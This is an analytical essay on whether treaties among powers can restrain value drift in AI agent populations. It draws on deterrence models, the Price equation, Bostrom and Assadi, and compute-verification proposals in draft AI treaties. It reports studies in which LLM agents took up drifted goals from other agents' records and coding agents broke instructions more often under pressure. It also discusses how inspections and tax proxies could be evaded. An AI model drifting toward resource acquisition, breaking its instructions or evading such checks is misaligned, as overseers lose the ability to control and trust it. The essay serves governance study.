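# Whether Treaties Can Restrain Value Drift Among AI Agents or Only Open Breaches

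## What a treaty can see, and how values can change without a breach

Treaties restrain competition among states mostly by limiting things inspectors can count. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country pledged to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement. Gan (2026) observes that each of these agreements relied on terms the parties could check, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development. Proposed AI treaties follow the same pattern. Under one plan Gan examines, the United States and China would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

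If a treaty allows each side 1,500 warheads and inspectors find 1,501, the breach is a specific object, found on a known date, and a government has to answer for it. Now suppose a treaty caps the number of AI chips in each of three countries, and companies there use the chips to run millions of AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. All three countries stay under the cap. The companies copy the agents that earn the most and retire the others. After ten years, the typical agent puts more weight on acquiring resources, and less on the people it works for, than it did when the treaty began, although no party has broken any rule. People disagree about whether an arrangement among independent powers could restrain a change like that or could only catch open breaches like the extra warhead.

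*Value drift* is a lasting change in the goals or values that guide a population of agents, which the population's earlier members did not choose. Biologists use "drift" for random change in gene frequencies, but value drift may have a steady direction. *Overt defection* is an act that breaks an agreement and that other parties can observe, date and attribute to someone. A data centre that a state hides inside a mountain also counts, because inspectors who find it can tell whose it is and roughly when the digging started. Specialists would call this a covert violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals mainly with such violations and defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules.

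A *disposition* is harder to detect than either kind of violation. It is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including circumstances that have not yet arisen. An agent may be disposed to seize resources whenever nobody can stop it, yet never have done so because somebody has always been able to stop it.

The remaining terms concern who does the restraining. A *treaty regime* is an agreement among independent powers, plus its rules, monitoring and sanctions. *Polycentric enforcement* is enforcement by several independent bodies, none of which rules the others. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* takes a small example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. A *singleton*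 is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) applies it broadly. A world government would qualify, and so would a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A very strong treaty regime might therefore already be a singleton. Assadi also finds the border between the two blurred, and is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation was one state or many. Some of the disagreement about whether treaties are enough is probably about where that border lies.

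### When deterrence works

The theory of deterrence treats a breach as a choice with a price. Let G be what a party gains from a breach, p the chance that others detect it, and F the penalty that follows. The party complies when

G < p × F

If a party gains 10 by cheating and the penalty is 50, the chance of detection must exceed 10/50, or 20%, to deter cheating. At 15%, the expected penalty is only 7.5, which is less than the gain. Doubling the penalty to 100 would lower the required chance of detection to 10%.

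The general reasoning is familiar from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Ikle (1960) had made a related point about arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. Ikle considered consequences ranging from world disapproval to military measures that go beyond restoring the earlier balance.

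Real detectors also raise false alarms, and Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, built these into the condition. Let x be the chance that the inspecting side responds when the other party cheats, and y the chance that it holds back when the other party complies. Score the inspected party's best outcome (cheating that meets no response) as 1 and its worst (a groundless accusation) as 0. If accepted compliance is worth V3 to that party, and cheating that meets a response is worth V2, it complies as long as

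x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

If V3 is 0.8 and V2 is 0.2, x must exceed 30% when inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 5% of the time. When they do so 30% of the time, x must exceed 55%, because honesty then brings little benefit.

Detection also has to come in time. In Gan's model, a country that secretly resumes AI development during a pause catches up with the frozen leader faster the longer the pause has lasted, because computing power keeps growing. In an illustrative calibration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years, and after month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth.

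An AI treaty faces considerable practical obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a regime's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheat will pick whichever route inspectors watch least. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single open-research analysis for the claim that outsiders can detect a computing facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip), and it leaves open what anyone should do after a detection. Still, better sensors or stiffer penalties would help, because these are problems of finding objects and holding someone accountable for them.

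### Why drift escapes the condition

They would do much less about drift, because the condition describes someone making a decision. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) explicitly assumes that in an inspection game, the standard mathematical model of the subject, the inspected party carries out any illegal action strategically.

In the example of the three countries, there may be no such decision. The companies made thousands of small, lawful choices about which agents to keep, mostly based on price or quality. Nobody weighed a gain of 10 against a risk of losing 50. Raising the penalty to 5,000 would not change any of those choices, since none of them was a breach.

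There may also be no date on which the agents' values changed. The average agent's values shift each month by less than the error in any plausible measurement, so an inspector who compares the first year with the tenth may see a large change but find no month in which it happened.

Drift may also be hard to attribute, because agents and the methods for training them may cross borders and each company is under pressure from all its rivals at once. Deterrence depends on identifying the right party as well as noticing that something is wrong, so the expected penalty is the chance of noticing, times the chance of correct attribution, times F. If inspectors were certain to notice the drift but had only a 10% chance of attributing it correctly, a penalty of 50 would shrink to an expected 5, less than the gain of 10.

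A treaty could still restrain drift by making each state answerable for the dispositions of the agents on its territory, whether or not anyone there intended them to change. Each government would then have to decide how much to spend on preventing drift, and the earlier condition would apply to that decision. But p would become the chance of measuring a disposition correctly, which is a very different task from counting chips, and a false alarm would mean punishing a state for a change that never happened.

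### How selection moves a population

Selection requires variation within a population, inheritance (copies resemble their originals) and differential success (some types leave more copies than others). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied these conditions to AI agents, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a similar framework in which agents copy successful behaviour and discard the rest. Selection does not require anyone to want the result, or the favoured type to be common at the start. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that even a small minority of variants that maximise their own spread would displace the others.

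The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates this process from everything else that can change a population. Let qᵢ be the share of type i in the population and zᵢ its value on some trait, say the weight it puts on acquiring resources. Let q′ᵢ be the share of the next generation that descends from type i, and Δzᵢ the difference between those descendants and their ancestors. Writing z̄ for the population average, Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives

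Δz̄ = Σ (Δqᵢ) zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ (Δzᵢ)

In words, the change in the average equals a part due to some types leaving more descendants than others, plus a part due to descendants differing from their ancestors. If wᵢ is the fitness of type i, meaning the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness, the same equation reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, a fitness-weighted average, measures how the trait changes during transmission.

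Suppose half the agents in a population have a trait value of 0.2 and half have 0.6, so the average is 0.4. Each agent of the higher type leaves 1.5 copies for every copy left by an agent of the lower type. The higher type's share rises from 50% to 60%, which alone raises the average by 0.04. Suppose also that retraining raises every copy's value 0.05 above its original's. The new average is 0.49, and the equation divides the rise of 0.09 into 0.04 from selection and 0.05 from transmission. If retraining had instead lowered every copy's value by 0.04, the average would have stayed at 0.4, and an observer who tracked only the average would have missed the strong selection pressure that retraining was continually cancelling.

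The equation is an identity that holds for any population, and some critics have dismissed it as a tautology for that reason. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but rejects the dismissal, because restating a quantity can reveal relations that were hidden before. He also grants that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. So it cannot show that AI agents are drifting, but it does show that a treaty meant to hold an average steady can intervene both in which agents people copy and in what happens to those agents during copying.

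Following many rounds takes an assumption about how the advantage persists. Suppose a type starts at 1% of all agents, and its odds against the rest grow by 5% each generation. The starting odds are 1 to 99. To reach 99% of the population the odds must become 99 to 1, so they must grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations is

ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188

If a generation lasts a week, the whole replacement takes about 3.6 years. The type's share grows from 1% to about 1.05% in the first week and reaches only 10% after 49 weeks. Even at the midpoint, when the change is fastest, it gains only about 1.2 percentage points a week. If a generation lasts a day, the replacement takes about six months. If the advantage were 1% instead of 5%, it would take over 900 generations.

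The example's constant 5% advantage is unrealistic, because real advantages fluctuate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proves a more general version for a model with random shocks. The logarithm of the ratio between two types grows at the difference in their expected log growth rates, with fluctuations that grow like the square root of the number of generations. The trend therefore takes time to stand out from the noise. With a typical shock of 0.2 to the log odds each week, the 5% advantage adds up to about 0.5 after ten weeks, against noise of about 0.6. After 188 weeks, it reaches 9.2, against noise of about 2.7. By the time an inspector could be confident of the trend, much of the replacement might already have happened.

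### Where drift comes from, and whose values change

Drift can also occur without selection, when agents learn new goals from their surroundings or from one another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation, where agents were told to maximise profit while their surroundings pushed them towards other aims. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. The other models then spent ten steps continuing from the record of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, took up the drifted behaviour, while models trained to reason at length resisted it better. Agents that work from one another's records would give drift a way to spread, although drift within a single run is not yet a lasting change in a population.

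A one-off inspection can miss this sort of change. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents tended to break their instructions more often as a task went on, particularly under pressure, and concluded that companies cannot rely on initial compliance checks. Checking agents one at a time can also miss a distortion in the population as a whole. In the simulated conversations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), between 1.9% and 6.4% of personas moved from their initial value positions on the stricter of two criteria, depending on the model that played them, yet the spread of values across the simulated society still differed from what the experimenters had intended. These were role-played characters in a laboratory exercise, so the percentages are weak evidence about deployed agents. The more useful result for anyone drafting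 an inspection regime is that a population's values can be distorted even when most of its members hold steady.

The third source of drift is deliberate redesign. It fits a definition based on what people did not choose because each developer chooses only for its own product. A developer might retrain its agents to be more aggressive negotiators, perhaps because a rival has just done the same, and a hundred such choices can add up to a population that neither the earlier agents nor any of the developers would have picked. If all the powers openly agreed on new values for their agents and then installed them, the result would be a policy, and calling it drift would stretch the word.

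The values of AI developers can drift too, not only those of their agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) calls it familiar for a company to keep public-spirited language in its charter while competition makes profit and growth the criteria it actually uses. The paper offers this as an analogy for its simulated agents and does not measure it in real firms, though most people who have worked in a large company will find it plausible.

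States and whole societies can change in the same way. Assadi's historical example is farming, which spread without anyone deciding that the world should farm. It fed more people from the same land than foraging did, though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. Growing populations of farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Assadi adds that competition can alter what the competitors want, so even people who later gain the power to choose their future will choose it with values that competition has already changed.

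The distinction matters in practice because treaties bind states. A state can pass the obligation on to its developers, who can try to build it into their agents, and values may drift at any of these levels. Drift can also spread from agents to governments. Bostrom suggests that the agents that gain most from competition might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. A government whose values have drifted in this way may no longer want to impose the penalty F on anyone, and the deterrence condition would then fail even for ordinary warheads.

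There are four views on whether a treaty can control how agents' values change. Bostrom's is that only a singleton can control selection, because a lesser power that restrains itself loses ground to powers that do not. The second is that a treaty can steer values by using caps, taxes and subsidies on things that can be counted to alter the *fitness function*. This is the rule that determines which types of agent multiply, and nature and institutions set it together. The third is that parties will be able to check values directly once researchers can inspect artificial minds well enough to read their goals. The fourth is that limits on acts are enough, because agents whose values have not changed can compete with the rest as long as nobody can take what they have by force.

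## The view that only a single top-level authority can control selection

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if unguided competition would eliminate what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. He saw no strong reason to accept or reject that premise. Life's long record of progress on Earth does not settle the question, because observers would see a similar record even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. They would necessarily be living on one of the planets where it survived.

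### How the agents people value could lose out

Both of Bostrom's scenarios begin with uploads, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to rent skills than to keep them. One buys arithmetic from a specialist module when its accounts are due, another hires a language module, and some eventually hand over even the decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that still do everything themselves are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, so the others outcompete them. The resulting economy might be far more complex than today's yet contain nobody conscious who could enjoy its wealth.

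In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because agents that only work leave more copies. Bostrom calls agents that stay conscious and keep these interests "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for flourishing.

Bostrom doubts that jokes and music will keep surviving evolution as hard-to-fake signals of a fit mind, though this may be why they have survived so far. A peacock's tail similarly signals a fit body. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce by copying. Auditors might also be able to inspect an agent's qualities directly, which would take fewer resources than a display. Even a display that uses many resources may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

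Eudaemonic agents can lose out by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving, perhaps without any fall in their numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up resources that could have served better purposes. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction has less reason to accept his conclusion, since secure property rights might be enough to prevent it.

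### Why keeping unwanted types out is not enough

One remedy is to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, but that might require a static society that bans experiment. Bostrom grants that copying errors are solvable, because an upload can check that a copy is identical before running it. But new types could also arise when uploads combine modules or add abilities, and even through ordinary learning.

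Even a perfect ban on new types would fail if the original population already contained the wrong ones. Some people alive today would probably make as many copies of themselves as they could and give up all leisure to do it. Their copies would spread without any mutation, and Bostrom sees no way to remove such people that is both practical and ethical. He thinks laws against building AIs with hostile goals could help, but only as a supplement.

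The remaining option is to change the fitness function, for instance through taxes and subsidies, so that eudaemonic agents are the ones that multiply. Private donations would probably not cover the cost. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

### Selection one level up

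The argument for a singleton rests on competition between governments. A national government could control selection within its own borders, but selection would, as Bostrom puts it, "simply reemerge at a higher level". A power that favours eudaemonic activities gives up some productivity, and rivals that make no such sacrifice grow faster. In the long run, the first power must abandon its policy, or it becomes marginal or disappears.

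For example, suppose two powers start with equal numbers of AI agents. The first keeps its agents' average weight on acquiring resources at 0.2, and its agent population grows by 3% a year. The second lets the average settle at 0.6, and its population grows by 4% a year. Neither average changes, so an inspector inside either country would find no drift. But the world average rises from 0.40 to 0.49 after 100 years and to 0.58 after 300, when the first power has only about 5% of the agents. In the Price equation, the covariance between this weight and growth is now across powers instead of across agents. If those were monthly growth rates, the 300-year change would take 25 years.

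The first power may not wait that long. After ten years it still has almost 48% of the agents and has lost very little, but its government can see where the trend leads and may drop the policy at once. Bostrom expects this kind of anticipation to quickly produce changes that selection alone would take a long time to produce. This is a problem for a treaty, because a party might abandon its restraint for fear of rivals that have broken no rule and so far gained almost nothing.

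All this assumes that restraint is a competitive disadvantage and that selection has time to act on it. Recent history gives some reason to doubt this. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably make them more competitive. One explanation he considers is that technology changes too fast for selection to act on institutions, because the level of technology changes before the institutions best suited to it can spread.

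He doubts that this protection will last if technological progress slows down. Today's wealth also leaves people room for unprofitable choices and mistaken beliefs, but that may be temporary too. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says his opinion about a rebellion in Russia has very little to do with his evolutionary fitness, unlike a subsistence fisherman's beliefs about where the fish are. Technological progress could protect AI agents even less, because a population that copies itself in days needs much less time to adapt to each new technology.

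### How much of the dispute is verbal

Some treaties are compatible with the conclusion that only a singleton can control selection, because Bostrom uses the term broadly enough to include "a stable alliance of leading powers". A narrower reading would rule treaties out. In his paper on the term, Bostrom adds that a singleton could form simply because all advanced cultures came to accept the same values. If every arrangement capable of controlling selection counts as a singleton, the conclusion is close to true by definition.

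Other sources differ on how unified the controller must be. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which few alliances do. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on how deliberate choice could come to direct history, argues that many people with diverse preferences could steer the world without a single chooser, provided they foresaw disruptive new forces and agreed in time on how to avoid them. The essay says this would probably be harder for a decentralised group, because its members want different things and have to predict what their own interactions will produce.

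The dispute is partly about what to call the alliance, but Bostrom's argument holds only if the alliance has no outside competitors. If the United States and China jointly restrained their agents while a third power did not, the two countries would be in the position of the slower-growing power in the example. Bostrom would not call even a government of the whole Earth a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

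The alliance must also regulate its members' internal affairs, so that nothing that develops inside one of them can overturn the agreement. A treaty that caps each member's chips but lets them decide which agents to copy would not meet this requirement, even if every member complied.

Existing international bodies fall far short of these requirements. In Assadi's account, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons, but it cannot use force against them. If such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, he would call them a world government.

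Bostrom's singleton might not have to regulate much of daily life. It can contain agents with very different goals and allow experiments, as long as it can intervene when a development threatens its constitution. But it would have to notice the development first, and having no rivals does not help it do so. Bostrom briefly suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent authorises others it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, to reverse any change to its values that it would have rejected beforehand. A treaty could in principle require its members' agents to make such pacts, if the overseers' own values did not change.

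### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi allows for more than one way out of what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one living before the change would have chosen. He explains to Hear This Idea that the agents who emerge from the process may well think their world reasonable.

In his model, a world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent actors could do the same through strong multilateral coordination. A strong defensive advantage could also prevent it, because communities that others cannot overrun can ignore the competition. Bostrom would probably count the strongest forms of coordination as singletons, so the two authors differ mainly over whether good defences could make a singleton unnecessary.

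If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability cannot be lower than the probability of that combined absence. Assadi therefore multiplies:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no estimates, so the figures here are invented. With chances of 70%, 60% and 50%, the lower bound is 21%. The actual probability may be higher because a condition may hold and still have no effect. A world government might choose not to interfere, or it might last a million years and then break up, leaving most of the future to its competing successors. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AIs first. If that chance is 10%, the bound falls to about 19%.

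The second and third probabilities are conditional, which matters because whatever prevented a world government, such as mutual distrust, would probably hinder coordination too. Raising the second figure from 0.6 to 0.8 to account for this lifts the bound from 21% to 28%.

Bostrom thinks a singleton (a single top-level authority) is more likely than not to form eventually, because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

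Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs. But his formula requires less confidence at each step than that suggests. Someone who put each of the three factors at 0.21, which is optimistic but hardly absurd, would get a lower bound below 1%. This would still not show that the risk is small, since the real probability could be well above the bound.

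### What stands in the way of coordination

Whether treaties will be enough depends mainly on the second factor in the formula. Assadi bases his account of why coordination fails largely on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Two states that agreed on their chances of winning a war could divide what they were disputing according to those chances and avoid fighting. Often they cannot agree because each has information the other lacks, and sharing it can be dangerous. If the United States proved that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the proof might help an enemy find the retaliatory weapons. Other information, such as a leader's resolve, is hard to prove at all.

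Even if two states shared information, they would still have a commitment problem. Suppose they agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so it receives 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from making new demands. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if the agents it allowed a party to keep helped that party build better ones.

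Assadi discusses several technologies that might help. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a claim without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could show a leader's resolve, and AI assistants might make fewer mistakes in complicated negotiations. *The Choice Transition* goes further and imagines AI negotiators that see both sides' secrets and exist only until they have worked out a deal.

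As a way for parties to commit to an agreement, Assadi cites a proposal that countries joining an environmental treaty should put large sums in escrow and forfeit the money if they break the treaty. He also mentions "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement.

Assadi is wary of relying on code inspection. In a 2015 contest in writing deceptive code, entrants had to sabotage a program for nuclear inspections. The winning program looked harmless but could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling fake weapons while it kept real ones. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than human brains are to humans.

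These technologies would also do more against cheating than against drift. A lie detector might show that a president sincerely means to keep the treaty, but the president may not know how the country's agents are changing.

Rising wealth might also make bargains easier, since people who already have a lot gain less from taking more. Assadi cautions that this is a fact about present-day human psychology, which could change. It would be odd to rely on it if the worry is that competition favours agents that always want more.

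### The danger of a permanent bad regime

A singleton able to control selection could also be a tyranny. Bostrom warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many turns bad, some of its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and the example of better societies can inspire a revolution. A world regime would face none of these checks, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

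Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could survive stagnation because it would have nobody to fall behind, and that stagnation could even help keep it stable. A singleton could control selection because it would have no outside competitors, but for the same reason a bad one would be very hard to remove.

Bostrom leaves open what anyone should do now, even if a singleton turns out to be the only remedy. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, but he is not very hopeful about either. If competition has shaped history more than decisions have, a decision to stop competition may have little effect.

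## The view that a treaty can steer values through what it can count

Bostrom would have his singleton keep valued agents alive by changing the fitness function. On the second view, independent powers would do this by treaty. They would control what agents need in order to multiply, such as chips, and would not have to find out what any agent wants.

The best argument for this view comes from the Price equation. If agents of every type leave the same number of copies, selection between types cannot change the average of any trait, including traits nobody has thought to measure. In the earlier example, the average rose by 0.09, of which 0.04 was due to selection. A treaty that gave both types the same quota would remove that 0.04 without anyone needing to know either type's trait value.

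A quota on copies would not remove the 0.05 that came from retraining, because it does not control what developers do to the copies. Selection could also continue within a type if its more acquisitive members left more copies than the rest. And equal quotas would preserve bad types along with good ones and stop useful new agents from spreading, so a workable treaty would probably need different terms for different types.

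### What a treaty could count

A treaty could start by capping computing power, since inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform. But a cap steers values only if the unwanted types of agent need more computing power than the valued ones. If it slows every type equally, it mainly delays the takeover. For example, if an unwanted type grows by 10% a period and a valued type by 6%, halving both rates makes the takeover last almost twice as long but still leaves the unwanted type ahead. A fixed ceiling on total computing power could make things worse, because any loss of share would then mean fewer agents of the valued type. In a growing economy, their numbers can rise even as their share falls.

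Limits on the number of running copies depend on a different assumption, that wealth gives agents room for activities that do not pay. Bostrom points out that uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast, and average income would fall to subsistence level. A limit on copying could prevent this without distinguishing between types of agent, and it would help the valued types if the assumption about wealth holds. But it is hard to decide what counts as one copy. A company limited to 1,000 agents could build larger ones that each do the work of ten.

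Bostrom also suggests restricting what non-eudaemonic agents may own. Inspectors would then count registered assets, on the assumption that an agent without property cannot pay for copies of itself. That assumption already looks weak, because companies copy today's AI agents by the million for their own purposes, even though the agents legally own nothing.

Property law protects only what agents already have, so resources that nobody owns yet are a separate problem. Bostrom expects the most efficient agents to reach unclaimed space, sunlight and matter first. A treaty could allot claims in advance and count how many each type holds. If it only penalised agents for claiming quickly, it would also penalise valued types that did so to keep resources from their rivals. Sharing out space would not remove the need to limit copying. Even expansion at the speed of light would add resources only in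 proportion to the square of the elapsed time, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially.

A treaty might also require a licence to train successors. Inspectors can count licences and training runs, but the rule works only if licensed agents pass on their values. Bostrom imagines a singleton whose space colonisers all have a basic desire to obey its laws, including one requiring their offspring to share that desire. Checks on reproduction would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

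How quickly the risk of failure approached zero would matter. If each generation has a 1% chance of failing to pass on the desire, the chance of at least one failure in 100 generations is 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. But if the risk falls only to 1%/n in generation n, a failure is eventually certain, even though the risk still approaches zero. This proposal also depends on the ability to inspect minds, because counting can't show whether an agent has a desire.

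### Why Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban

Bostrom's example of something to tax is outsourcing, in which uploads rent skills instead of keeping them. A ban would be simple but wasteful, because his scenario assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Under a tax, uploads would still outsource the jobs where it brings the greatest return, and the authorities could set the rate high enough for eudaemonic agents to keep thriving. The authorities would also subsidise eudaemonic kinds of mind.

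Bostrom does not want to tax every non-eudaemonic agent out of existence. Many would be harmless, and some would be useful to eudaemonic agents in the way that other species are useful to people. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and then robots without feelings raise the total to 300 and keep half. The eudaemonic share has dropped from 90% to 50%, but eudaemonic wealth has grown from 90 units to 150. Bostrom cares mainly about how much eudaemonic agents own, not their share, so he worries only about types of agent that would reduce that amount.

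The tax falls on outsourcing, which an auditor could find in contracts and accounts. Bostrom fears the loss of consciousness, which no auditor can measure, so outsourcing serves as a *proxy* for it (something measurable that a rule uses in place of its real concern). If uploads could lose consciousness without outsourcing anything, they would owe no tax.

### When the ability to escape is inherited

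Take the competitor that grows by 10% a period and the valued type that grows by 6%. A tax that removes 40% of the competitor's growth makes the two equal, since

10% × (1 − 0.4) = 6%

Suppose half the competitors, chosen at random each period, escape the tax. They grow by 10%, so the others must grow by only 2% for the average to be 6%, and the tax has to be 80%. In general, the share caught times the tax rate must equal 0.4. If inspectors catch less than 40% of competitors, even a tax that takes all the growth of those caught is too low.

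Random escape is therefore manageable as long as inspectors catch enough of it. Inherited escape is much worse. Suppose the two types start with equal numbers, and 1% of competitors have a feature that lets them escape the tax and that every copy inherits. The number of agents with this feature grows by 10% a period whatever the tax rate. They match the valued type in number after about 125 periods, and their lead keeps growing after that.

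A higher tax does not delay this, but it makes the untaxed line take over the competitor population sooner, because it holds back only the competitors that pay it. The line makes up half of all competitors after about 124 periods at a 40% tax, and after about 61 at 80%.

A proxy must therefore be hard to escape by any method that copies can inherit. Inspectors would not have to find every evader at once, because the untaxed line would grow more slowly than the valued type if they permanently brought more than about 3.6% of it back into the tax each period. Looking for new escape methods may therefore be more effective than raising the tax rate.

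Subsidies have a similar weakness, because competitors that can pass for the valued type will collect them too. Raising the valued type's growth from 6% to 10% takes a subsidy of about 67% of its original growth. If the competitors' copies can also pass, the subsidy funds the takeover it was meant to prevent.

Agents can also change type, a possibility Bostrom raises when he explains why a free market might fail to protect eudaemonic agents. Suppose nobody escapes the tax, but 2% of valued agents turn into competitors each period and none turn back. The competitors now take over at a 40% tax, and at 80% they settle at about 53% of the population. A treaty that taxes growth but ignores retraining could therefore fail even with perfect collection.

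### How inspectors would verify computing power

Proposals for AI treaties mostly rely on computing power, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains why. It suggests that countries would ideally restrict dangerous development, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But researchers understand AI safety too poorly to specify such a standard, so the report instead uses the amount of computing in pre-training, the first stage of training.

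Inspectors would begin by locating the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or manufacturers could build chips that prove roughly where they are by how quickly they answer servers around the world. The report favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

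Operators would then have to keep a register of the work the chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years for a run of that size, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An operator who left 1% of those hours unexplained could finish a forbidden run in four months.

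Inspectors could check the register by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but send out only enough to answer users' questions, which would make training across several groups very inefficient. Another proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would record what the chip does.

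Most of this equipment is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. According to the paper, states could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that independent auditors can check whether companies keep to limits on how they develop and deploy the most advanced systems.

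*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that even perfect verification would not show whether a rule achieves its purpose. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so they settled for limiting computing power as "an available proxy". To restrain drift, computing power would also have to track what agents want. There is little reason to expect that, because a small agent can be as acquisitive as a large one.

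### What the draft treaties leave free to vary

The main provision of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write, bans developing AI systems above a set amount of computing power. A cap alone leaves developers free to find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now.

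Their own draft therefore restricts methods and research too. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site and see the code and data. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have to stay below 10²³ operations. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better chips. Parties would interview researchers and track where they worked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same three thresholds.

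Much AI work would remain unrestricted. Anyone could carry out training runs below 10²² operations (about a week's work for 16 H100s) without approval, and the article on training sets no limit on the number of runs. Developers could keep running existing models and adapting AI to particular uses such as medicine or robotics. They could also change an agent's instructions as often as they like, because the restricted methods do not include prompting or anything else that leaves a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same exception in its *Article II*.

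That leaves enough freedom for values to drift. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. Companies could give these models different instructions, retrain them slightly, copy the versions that earned the most and delete the rest. The treaty would slow the arrival of new types but would not restrict selection among existing ones. Bostrom's objection to banning new types also applies here, since some unwanted types may already exist.

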